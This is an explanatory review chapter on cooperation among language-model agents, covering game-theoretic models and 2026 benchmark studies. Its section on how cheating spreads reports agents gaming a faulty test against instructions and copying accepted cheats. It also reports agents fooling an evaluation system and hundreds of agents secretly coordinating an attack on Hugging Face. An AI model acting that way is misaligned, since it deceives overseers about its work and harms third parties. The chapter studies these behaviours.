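Unlike the conditional cooperators in Granovetter's model, most of the other models gave less when the group included more copies of Grok 4.20, which gives far more than its share. With five Groks, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units instead of its usual 20. Giving less is sensible in a game with a fixed target, because each unit one player gives reduces what the others need to give. Qwen3-235B also did the opposite of its partners when they were scripted players who never contributed. It gave more than usual, which was less sensible because the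 target was then out of reach.

A single agent could make an otherwise successful group fail. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, usually by contributing exactly 2 units each in all ten rounds. When one Qwen3-235B replaced a Gemini, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically gave 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, which left the total 2 units short of the target. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok usually gave more than they needed to, so they could still reach the target when one agent gave 2 units less.

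Qwen gains nothing from this in absolute terms. Suppose agents have a 90% risk of losing everything they have left if the group misses its target. If everyone contributes 20 of their 40 units, they each keep 20 for certain. If Qwen stops at 18, it has 22 left, but the risk of loss reduces its expected payoff to 2.2 and each Gemini's to 2. Everyone is much worse off, but Qwen is slightly ahead of the others. In any group, unless the loss is certain, an agent that contributes less than the others has a higher expected payoff than they do, whether or not the group reaches its target.

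This matters if owners keep the agents that earn the most. Huynh and colleagues used the recorded payoffs to simulate agents that occasionally compare earnings and tend to switch to the model of a higher earner. When the whole population was one group of six, Qwen became the most common model, because agents could compare themselves only with others in that group. At 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random.

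In a population of 30, with agents assigned to tables at random, selection favoured Gemini at 50% and 90% risk. In this setup, a model that makes its own table fail can fall behind agents at other tables. The result changed with as few as seven or eight agents. But at 10% risk, Qwen won in both populations. The winners also changed when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the candidate models or made agents less sensitive to differences in earnings. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the comparison group matters than that any particular model would spread.

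### Telling agents that they are similar

Agents that know they think alike may have a reason to cooperate that other agents lack. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma always make the same choice, they can only both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better for both. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow this argument when the similarity is only partial. They gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% and asked for a single choice.

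With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of its choices, and went back to defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o chose almost at random throughout. Each model made only ten choices at each score, so the percentages are rough.

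Many of the models treated the score as the probability s that the other player would make the same choice as them. How high s must be for cooperating to be better depends on what the other player does the rest of the time. In the earlier game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the other player always defects when it doesn't match the model's choice, the expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better when s is above one third. If it always does the opposite when it doesn't match, the expected payoff for defecting is s + 5(1 − s), so s has to be above about 71%. The models usually assumed that a player who didn't match would defect.

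Under evidential decision theory, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose, whereas under causal decision theory it should count only what its choice causes. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't cause the other player to defect. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally, which explains why even a score of 100% didn't lead it to cooperate.

Even if the argument is sound, the similarity score has to be informative. In a further test, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came either from a particular set of questions, such as moral dilemmas or a personality test, or from random coin tosses and die rolls. The stated source made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when told the score was random. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored random scores, but still sometimes cooperated when the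 score was 100%. An agent might therefore be able to exploit these models just by claiming to be similar to them.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores by comparing the models' answers. Scores were high when the answers came from moral dilemmas or personality questions, and the models then achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. The models almost always defected when the scores came from a very difficult exam, which produced low scores. The same agents can therefore cooperate or defect depending on the test used to compare them.

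### How cheating spreads

Agents also pick up behaviour that their owners don't want. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to treat the test as a special case, and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. The study counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

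Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each teammate's submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. This rate differed from that of agents working alone mainly because of one added sentence, which explained that the check would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

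Some problems may have been more tempting to cheat on than others, which would produce both more cheats in the record and more cheating afterwards. Vaid avoided this confound by planting cheats in the record and varying how many an agent saw.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

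About 44% of the Luna agents would cheat without seeing an example, and about another 52% needed only one, so cheating would spread very easily through a group of them. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in an earlier experiment Claude Opus 4.7 was much more likely to copy a cheat than GPT-5.5, so which models copy more readily may depend on the set-up.

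Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because acceptance looks like permission, or because the cheat shows them how to pass a test that they couldn't pass honestly. Both seem to play a part. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, so acceptance matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

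The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but their warnings kept it to 12%. On another problem, only the planted agent cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

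Warnings worked best before the check had approved anything. In the smaller teams, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning that named the faulty test and the rule if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

In a Google DeepMind experiment described in the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents worked on 71 open problems and shared every successful submission. One agent found a way to fool the evaluation system, and the method spread through the shared library and later through messages. Some agents objected to the trick, while others were reluctant at first but used the trick because they were competing with other agents.

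According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a security test in July 2026 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue, so this was unwanted coordination rather than a failure to coordinate. Anderson (2026) cautions in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents that found each other were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much their peers changed their behaviour.

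## Cooperation when agents cannot see what others did

The threat that sustains cooperation in the four-player public goods game works only if players notice when someone withholds a contribution. Agents can't always tell, as the false progress report in *CooperBench* showed. They can also mistakenly punish a partner that did its share.

### Public and private signals

A *signal* is what a player observes about the others' actions. Under perfect monitoring, the signal is the action itself. Under *imperfect public monitoring*, everyone sees the same signal, but it may be misleading. For example, agents that share a compute budget might all see how much is left. A sudden drop could mean that one agent was greedy, or that a job needed more than its owner expected.

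Under *private monitoring*, each player gets its own signal and doesn't know what the others saw. An agent that waits a long time for a colleague's reply may conclude that the colleague is neglecting it, but a third agent that got an immediate reply from the same colleague has no reason to think so.

A public signal can be wrong without causing disagreement. Every agent sees the same signal and knows that the others see it too, so they can all start punishing in one round and stop together in a later one.

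### False alarms in the four-player game

Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, with each player earning 32 tokens a round if everyone contributes and 20 if nobody does. After each round there is a 0.9 chance of another, so the game lasts ten rounds on average.

The players no longer see the contributions, but they all see a report on each player. The report always lists a player who withheld as a defector, but 2% of the time it also lists a contributor as one. The players learn their earnings only when the game ends, since they could otherwise use them to work out the total in the pot. They all contribute until a report lists a defector, and then never contribute again.

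Without errors, each player would expect 32 × 10 = 320 tokens. With errors, the calculation has four steps:

1. The chance that all four reports are correct is 0.98⁴, or 92.24%. In the other 7.76% of rounds, a false alarm ends cooperation.
2. Once cooperation has ended, a player who reaches another round expects 20 × 10 = 200 tokens from then on.
3. Let V be the expected total while cooperation lasts. A player gets 32 now, and if there is another round, it is worth V after correct reports and 200 after a false alarm. So V = 32 + 0.9 × (0.9224V + 0.0776 × 200).
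4. Collecting the terms gives 0.1699V = 45.97, so V is about 271.

A player who defects at once gets 44 tokens and then expects 0.9 × 200 = 180, for a total of 224. The errors leave each player about 49 tokens worse off, but contributing is still clearly better than defecting. Contributing would be better even if the reports missed half of all real defections, because defecting once would then yield about 254.

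False alarms have the same effect as a shorter game. Cooperation lasts another round only if the game continues and all four reports are correct. The probability of both is 0.9 × 0.9224, or about 83%. The threat works only if this probability is at least 50%, the same threshold that applied to the chance of another round when everyone could see the contributions. The players could therefore tolerate an error rate of up to about 13.7% per contribution, although a larger group would have more contributions to misread.

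### How much to forgive

When everyone follows the rule, only a mistake can trigger punishment, so permanent punishment is harsh. The players could instead stop contributing for a fixed number of rounds and then start again. The table compares always following such a rule with defecting once and then following it.

| Rounds without contributions | Follow the rule | Defect once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 312 | 315 |
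| 2 | 306 | 301 |
| 3 | 301 | 290 |
| 5 | 293 | 274 |
| All later rounds | 271 | 224 |

Shorter punishments waste less after a false alarm, but one round is too short to deter defection. A player gains 12 by defecting and has a 90% chance of losing 12 in the punishment round, so the expected loss is smaller than the gain. A player who withheld every time the others resumed cooperating would average 326 tokens and leave the others with about 221 each.

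Two rounds of punishment are enough in this example, and each player then expects 35 more tokens than under permanent punishment. But the milder rule works only if the chance of another round is at least about 70%, compared with 54% for permanent punishment. Players who are unsure how long their project will last may have to choose a harsher rule and accept more damage from false alarms.

They could also keep the permanent punishment but ignore most alarms at random. Ignoring 85% of them would raise the expected total to about 309 and still be barely enough to deter defection. But everyone would have to see the same random draw, or some players would punish while others contributed.

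Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same trade-off in a cartel. Each firm gains by secretly selling more than its agreed share, which pushes the price down. Weak demand also lowers the price, so the firms can't tell whether a low price comes from cheating or weak demand. They can still sustain the cartel by restricting sales while the price stays above a threshold, competing for several periods when it drops below, and then restricting sales again.

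The firms in this model have price wars even though nobody cheats. They may all realise that weak demand caused the low prices, but if they didn't punish low prices, each firm would have a reason to cheat. The same rule of punishing low prices could help pricing agents collude without seeing each other's sales.

### Signals that identify the defector

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves a much more general result. Folk theorems describe which payoffs players can sustain in a repeated game. Under this theorem's conditions, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least what they could secure against hostile opponents. In the public goods game, that includes 32 a round for everyone, or payoffs very close to it.

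The main condition is that the signal can distinguish between players. There must be combinations of actions from which a deviation by one player never produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by another. Reports that name each player can meet this condition. A report of the total in the pot can't when everyone is supposed to contribute the same amount, because 20 missing tokens look the same whoever withheld them.

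Stopping all contributions still works as a punishment if players see only the total, but it is wasteful. In one round without contributions, the suspect loses 12 tokens and the group as a whole loses 48. If the report identifies a suspect, the players could instead make the suspect contribute alone for a round. The suspect then gets 8 tokens instead of 32 and each of the others gets 28, so the suspect loses 24 and the group loses only 36.

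One such round is enough to deter defection, because a 90% chance of losing 24 tokens outweighs a gain of 12. The suspect also has a reason to accept the punishment, since refusing would save 12 tokens now but bring the same punishment in the next round.

System designers can sometimes let agents see what others did. The shared cluster in *Worse Together* recorded which agent stopped each job, so an agent could respond to the one responsible rather than withdraw from the whole group.

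The theorem is less helpful for a particular deployment because it shows only that players can cooperate if they are patient enough. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 8*, a set of MIT course slides, that it is a separate question how patience, monitoring and the game's payoffs jointly determine the prospects for cooperation.

### When each player sees something different

Now suppose each player gets a separate report on each of the other three, with the same 2% error rate and independent errors. Each round then has twelve reports instead of four, and the chance that all are correct is 0.98¹², or 78%. If everyone still stops contributing for good after seeing a report of defection, each player expects about 247 tokens.

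More seriously, players no longer want to carry out the threat. Suppose Ann's report lists Bob as a defector. Everyone was supposed to contribute, so Ann should assume the report is wrong. There is an 83% chance that the nine reports to the other players were all correct, in which case those players are about to contribute again.

If Ann stops contributing, she will probably get 44 tokens once, but the others will see her defect and cooperation will end, so her expected total is about 223 tokens. If she ignores the report and keeps contributing, her expected total is about 239. She is better off ignoring it, and so is anyone else in her position. But if everyone ignores such reports, Bob can defect without consequences.

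This problem doesn't arise with a public report. Ann would know the others had seen the same alarm and were about to stop. Contributing alone would then give her 8 tokens in that round instead of 20, so she would stop too, even if she was sure Bob was innocent.

Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of these games to the players' lack of shared information, and reports that theorists had only recently shown that cooperation is possible in some classes of them. Mailath and Morris, in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, examine how players can fail to coordinate even when they all see nearly the same signals. If a punishment can last forever, a disagreement about whether it has started can also last forever. Rules that depend only on the last few rounds avoid this, because players eventually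 forget the signal they disagreed about.

Communication can also help. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) proves a folk theorem for players who can exchange public *cheap talk*, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. The theorem requires, roughly, that a player's different actions lead to statistically different signals. In the example, Ann could announce what she had seen and ask whether anyone else had seen it too. But players may have reasons to lie about their signals, so the equilibrium has to make honest reports worthwhile. A reputation record that all the agents can read serves a similar purpose.

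### Existence and discovery

All these theorems show that cooperative equilibria exist, but not how players would find one instead of settling for mutual defection.

The main theorem in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) concerns agents that learn to predict each other's play and eventually choose nearly the best response. Under further conditions on the game and on what the agents initially consider possible, their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. That equilibrium could be mutual defection, so the theorem does not guarantee cooperation.

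Kang then had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of another round after that. The prompt described a cooperative plan and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan was to cooperate, retaliate for three rounds after being exploited, and then forgive.

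The agents chose their actions in one of three ways. Some answered directly, with the model's reasoning switched off. Some predicted the other agent's next move before choosing their own. The rest inferred which strategy from a list the other agent was using, then simulated how their own options would play out against it.

In one experiment, the agents knew the payoffs. In another, they received only their own payoff after each round, with random noise added, and had to work out what each outcome was worth. The table shows the range across the five games for rounds 190 to 200, with 20 runs of each game.

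| How agents chose | On the cooperative plan, payoffs known | On the cooperative plan, payoffs hidden | In any equilibrium, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 0% | 0–10% | 69–100% |
| Predicted the next move | 0% | 0–15% | 60–100% |
| Inferred the strategy and planned | 99.5–100% | 73–79% | 90–100% |

The last column includes actions that are stable in a single round, such as mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma with hidden payoffs, agents that answered directly were in equilibrium in 100% of rounds and cooperated in none, so they must have been defecting against each other. Agents reached an equilibrium easily, but only those that looked beyond the next move followed the cooperative plan, even though the prompt had stated it.

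Hiding the payoffs reduced the planning agents' success by about a quarter. But they could still see every action, so they always knew whether the other agent had defected. The experiment therefore tests uncertainty about an agent's own incentives rather than poor monitoring. The agents also had considerable help, because the list of possible payoff tables included the correct one. In *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010) give conditions for a folk theorem when players are unsure of both the payoffs and how the public signal relates to their actions, which is a harder case than Kang's agents faced.

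### Using a shared signal without any temptation to defect

Agents can have trouble coordinating from a public signal even when nobody gains by defecting. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, tested this with a game called Group Binary Search. Each player picks a number, and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target within 15 rounds. The players can't communicate or see each other's choices. After each round, they all get the same feedback, either the direction of the error ("too low") or its direction and exact size ("too low by 25").

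Each group had 2 to 17 players and played ten games, alternating between the two kinds of feedback. Maini and colleagues matched the group sizes and targets to those of an earlier experiment with people. The table shows the percentage of games solved by groups of people and by groups of identical models instructed to think step by step.

| Players | 2–3, exact | 2–3, direction | 4–7, exact | 4–7, direction | 10–17, exact | 10–17, direction |
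|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 86% | 64% | 48% | 50% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 30% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 100% | 95% | 72% | 56% | 45% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 89% | 12% | 56% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 95% | 4% | 76% | 5% | 15% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that the models generally did worse than people. That is true of Gemini and Llama with exact feedback, but in groups of four to seven, both DeepSeek models solved more games than people did. Each percentage for those groups comes from only 25 games, and all four models are now old.

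People solved more games, and solved them faster, when they knew the exact error. Groups of two or three averaged 4.3 rounds with exact feedback and 9.3 when told only the direction of the error, counting each unsolved game as 15 rounds. Three of the four models did no worse with only the direction, and Llama solved twice as many small-group games that way.

The reason is probably that exact feedback makes it easy to overreact. Suppose two players are 34 below the target. They reach it if each adds 17, but if each tries to correct the whole error by adding 34, they end up 34 above it, then 34 below it again, and so on. With three players doing the same, the size of the error doubles every round. In general, if a group's total correction is r times the error, the new error is (1 − r) times the old one.

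On average, people corrected 77% of the error, leaving 23% of it. The models corrected 139%, so they overshot the target by 39% of the original error. That average would still bring a group closer to the target, so the failures must come from groups that overreacted much more. In the large groups that failed, Gemini finished an average of 147 away from the target when given exact feedback and 23 away when given only the direction.

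Some agents did work out their share of the correction. A DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus agent in a two-player game recalled raising its number from 25 to 42 after learning that the total was 34 too low. The increase of 17 was half of the needed correction.

Some people also made the problem simpler by keeping the same number throughout a game, which left fewer players for the others to adjust to. In games with exact feedback, 4% of people in small groups and 19% in large groups did this. No model agent did, and many changed their number in every round. Unlike people, the models also did not reliably improve from one game to the next.

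Mixing three models made the groups more varied but not more successful. With exact feedback, mixed groups of two or three solved only 14% of their games. Maini and colleagues also showed agents the group's total and told them to develop a distinct role and react less if the others seemed to be overreacting. In small groups, this slowed the models down in five of six comparisons.

Training had a clearer effect. Maini and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-14B for keeping its number whenever it gave a coherent reason for doing so. The chance that it kept its number rose from almost zero to almost 100% during training. Versions from the middle of training often solved the most games, since a group in which no agent changes its number can't correct its error either.

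### Learning to cooperate with a restricted view

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) studies small neural networks rather than language models. They learn by trial and error over millions of steps (reinforcement learning). In the game Clean Up, five agents each earn a point for every apple they eat. Apples stop growing if waste fills the river, but an agent earns nothing for cleaning it. Agents that learned only from their own points harvested a combined 248 apples per game.

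Adding the others' rewards to each agent's own objective can make such agents cooperate, but an agent in the real world can rarely see how much another agent values an outcome. Mohamed and colleagues hid the others' rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then applied that prediction to what it saw happen to the others to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

Agents that wanted the others to do well could still cooperate using these estimates. They harvested 1,286 apples, compared with 1,530 for similar agents that saw the true rewards. But the poorest agent got 83 apples when agents used estimates, while the poorest agent in the group that saw the true rewards spent the game cleaning and so got nothing.

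Agents that disliked inequality did better with estimates of other agents' rewards than with the true rewards. They harvested 1,353 apples instead of 964, and the poorest agent got 251 instead of 96. The agents using estimates had another advantage, as they also estimated what each agent was likely to earn in future. Without those predictions, an agent cleaning the river seems to be falling behind, even though apples are about to grow for it.

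Mohamed and colleagues then restricted each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window, which covered at most half of the map. The altruistic agents still harvested about 1,280 apples without a memory and 1,725 with one. The inequality-averse agents harvested none without a memory and about 400 with one.

The problem was the look-ahead, which required an agent to judge another's prospects from a small window onto a different part of the map. Agents reacted to inequalities that did not exist, much like players who punish after a false alarm. Their reward estimates stayed almost perfectly correlated with the true rewards despite the missing view. Removing the look-ahead raised the harvest from zero to 111 apples, even though the agents still had no memory. Agents that saw the true rewards harvested 573 apples without the look-ahead and none with it, so giving them accurate rewards did not solve the problem.

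Even with the restricted view, each agent still received the others' observations and actions during training, so it could learn from what they did. Agents that belong to different companies would rarely have access to this data.

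## Cooperation when each agent knows only part of the facts

Agents may also lack facts about the task itself, such as what another user needs or which parts are in stock. A teammate often has the missing fact, but it helps only if the agent that has to act on it receives it in time.

### The formal model

The standard model of such a team is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Take two robots searching a warehouse for a parcel. The model has four main parts:

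- **States:** every possible situation, here the positions of the parcel and both robots.
- **Joint actions:** at each step every agent chooses an action, and the combination determines how likely each next state is.
- **Private observations:** each agent then sees something of the new state, such as the nearest shelves, but not what the other agent sees.
- **Shared reward:** the team gets a single score, which depends on the state and the joint action.

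An agent's *policy* specifies an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive. The problem is to choose policies, one per agent, that maximize the team's expected total reward.

The number of possible policies grows extremely fast as tasks get longer. If an agent has two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, a five-step task has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations in which it needs an instruction. One agent therefore has 2³¹, or about two billion, possible policies, and two such agents have more than four billion billion possible pairs.

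An agent working alone has just as many policies, but it can avoid comparing them one by one by converting everything it has seen into a probability for each state and choosing the best action for those probabilities. In a team, an agent's best action also depends on what its partner is about to do, which depends on what the partner has seen. A planner therefore has to choose both agents' instructions together.

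In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no algorithm can always find the best joint plan for agents with partial observations in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If a widely believed conjecture is true, the hardest cases take even longer than exponential time. The result holds for just two agents, even if their combined observations always reveal the exact state. However, it concerns finding the best plan in the worst case, so a particular team may still do well with a simple rule.

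If agents could share every observation without noise, delay or penalty, one central controller could receive all the observations and choose all the actions, as *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) explains. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that the team's problem would then be in the same complexity class as a single agent's. But according to *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024), the general problem stays as hard as it is without communication when messages carry a penalty. Language-model agents face such a penalty because every message uses tokens and time. The team model also assumes a shared reward, but agents with different users may have reasons to withhold some facts.

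### What splitting the facts costs

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse agents with the same goal perform when the facts are split among them. In one test, a leader and two workers had to divide ten jobs. Each agent knew its own resources and some of the shared ones. They could talk for up to six rounds before the leader decided. The table shows the value of the final plan as a percentage of the best possible, with impossible plans scoring zero.

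| Model | Team, facts split | One agent with all the facts | Team, everyone has all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80% | 92% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60% | 59% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 41% | 55% |

*Worse Together* compares teams whose members all have the facts with teams whose members each have only some of them, while keeping the goal the same. This is half of the comparison needed to separate the effects of goals and information. Splitting the facts lowered the teams' scores by 5 to 34 points. Teams with all the facts beat a single agent for every model, so having several agents did no harm in itself. But the single agent had to decide in one round, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so discussion may have given the teams a chance to reason that the single agent didn't have.

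A fact can get lost at five points between the agent that has it and the agent that needs it. The first agent has to notice that the fact matters and send it. The second has to read it in time, believe it and act on it.

### Noticing that a fact matters

Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three facts in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different fact in favour of candidate B. Each agent alone has more reasons to prefer A, but together they have four reasons to prefer B and only three to prefer A. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile* and have used such tasks to study human groups since early work by Stasser and Titus.

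Anthropic had groups of four agents, each knowing only some of the facts, discuss a choice, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then vote. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, the majority chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of other Claude models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, because the facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the choices themselves were easy.

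People have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis finding that human groups discuss facts everyone knows much more than facts only one member knows. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes a second bias, people's tendency to share the facts that support the option they already prefer. The agents' votes don't show whether the agents failed to mention the decisive facts or failed to persuade each other.

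Sometimes an agent can't tell which fact matters until someone asks. Chu and Shen tested this in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) by giving one agent a repair manual and another the error code. The manual gave a yes-or-no answer for each of 16 or 64 codes. Without knowing the code, the agent with the manual has to send all the answers, which takes 64 bits for the longer manual. If the other agent sends the code first, the exchange takes 7 bits, 6 for the code and 1 for the answer.

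One agent had a code, the other had the manual, and messages were limited to 64 tokens. Two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the agent with the code spoke first, compared with 74 when the agent with the manual sent whatever part of it fitted. The difference disappeared when a more compact format let the whole manual fit within the limit. Asking first also helps only if the agent includes the code in its request. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, left it out in 32 of 50 exchanges and did no better than without asking.

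### Sending it in a usable form

An agent may send a message that leaves out the fact another agent needs. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the customer received. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the customer received the right one. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they could find out whether the order was correct by exchanging the connector types instead.

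In some other cases, agents only need to share their estimates. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be working or broken, and three agents each have a sensor that is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports a 70% chance of one, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343 to 27, or about 93%, which is what someone with all three readings would conclude. The connector case differs because neither fact means anything without the other.

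Chu and Shen tested this on 60 orders with several requirements each. Combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer for 44 orders, while passing on the underlying facts gave it for all 60. Both Qwen models had reported their estimates perfectly, so the missed orders were due entirely to the format of the messages. A system that asks each agent only for its conclusion and its confidence could have the same problem.

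Agents that act for different people also have to decide what to keep private. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five agents separate calendars and had them schedule a series of meetings, each with three participants. An agent might have to move its user's other appointments, some of which were more disruptive to move than others. For comparison, the researchers ran four simple programs that follow fixed rules.

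| What the programs exchange | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost | Information revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of every slot | 100% | 0.32 | 12.4 |
| Broad sets of offers | 99% | 0.46 | 23.6 |
| Only proposals and replies | 63% | 3.64 | 0.1 |
| Narrow sets of offers | 49% | 2.08 | 0.0 |

The last column measures how much an observer could learn about another user's calendar, in units roughly equivalent to slots. The programs that revealed almost nothing failed to schedule many of the meetings. But revealing more didn't always help, since making broad offers revealed the most and still did slightly worse than sending the costs.

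The results for language models are less clear-cut. When appointments had different costs, GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints at a rate of 6.3%, compared with 29.2% for the other models. It also had the highest avoidable cost, at 1.49, and the most uneven share of the burden. Avoidable cost measures disruption to the agent's own user, so GPT-5.4 Mini's users probably had to move appointments that mattered to them because it rarely mentioned these costs. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less about its users' calendars, yet it had the lowest avoidable cost, at 0.24, and scheduled about the same share of meetings. An agent can apparently keep most of a calendar private and still share the few details its partners need.

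The instructions may explain part of this. They prohibited agents from sharing their cost functions and told them to describe difficulty only in words, and GPT-5.4 Mini may have followed the rule more strictly than the others. Sending more messages did not reliably lower costs. No agent revealed the private reasons for appointments, such as a clinic visit.

Park, Kim and colleagues also found in *PAC-BENCH* that privacy rules make agents substantially worse at collaborating. Some agents broke the rules early on, some described things too vaguely to be useful, and some invented details.

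### Having it read in time

In the personal-assistant environment of *Worse Together*, one member of each group makes a specific request about the shared food order or booking, such as asking for just a side dish or offering to cover extra costs so the others pay less. Paliskara and colleagues found that a coordinator honoured this request in the final order or booking about twice as often as a peer-to-peer team did.

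In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that made the final commitment. But the request was in that agent's context, the text the model works from, in only 47–67% of runs. New messages wait until the system adds them to the context, so an agent can place an order before reading a message it has been sent. The dining philosophers had a similar problem when all five announced their plans at once and then had no chance to respond.

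When a user's request was in the ordering agent's context, the order matched it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% when it wasn't. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of reading the message, because it includes runs in which the requesting user's own agent placed the order. Reruns of failed cases provide better evidence, as they succeeded more often when the platform blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

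Even if every request arrived on time, many failures would remain, because agents ignored about a third or more of the requests they had in context. In 65–77% of team runs, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing the item the user had asked for.

### Believing it

Anthropic also tested what agents do with unreliable information. In each run, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted what honest scouts said. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

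Making agents more suspicious would make the hidden-profile groups do worse. Suppose an agent has probability t of accepting a lone report that contradicts everyone else's view. It is right with probability t when the report is true and 1 − t when it is false. If the two cases are equally common, the agent is right half the time whatever the value of t. Lowering t protects it from liars but also makes it more likely to ignore a teammate who has the decisive fact.

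To do better, an agent has to tell the two cases apart. The lying scout repeatedly contradicts other scouts who have seen the same road, so a record of past contradictions would expose it. In a hidden profile, the lone fact contradicts the others' conclusion but nothing they know. Anthropic points out that human institutions such as courts and peer review help people make this distinction, and agents have no equivalent yet.

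Even honest agents may give in to a majority that is wrong. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, describe this with a simple model. An agent that disagrees with the majority publicly goes along with it with probability c. If it does, it also comes to hold the majority's answer privately with probability a. If it speaks up instead, open disagreement leads agents to reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them to the right answer. A small minority with the right answer can grow only if:

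(1 − c) × γ > c × a

So c must be below γ/(γ + a). If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, for example, agents can hide their disagreement up to about 55% of the time before a wrong majority becomes permanent. If agents never came to believe what they said in public, a would be zero, and a correct minority could survive almost any amount of hiding.

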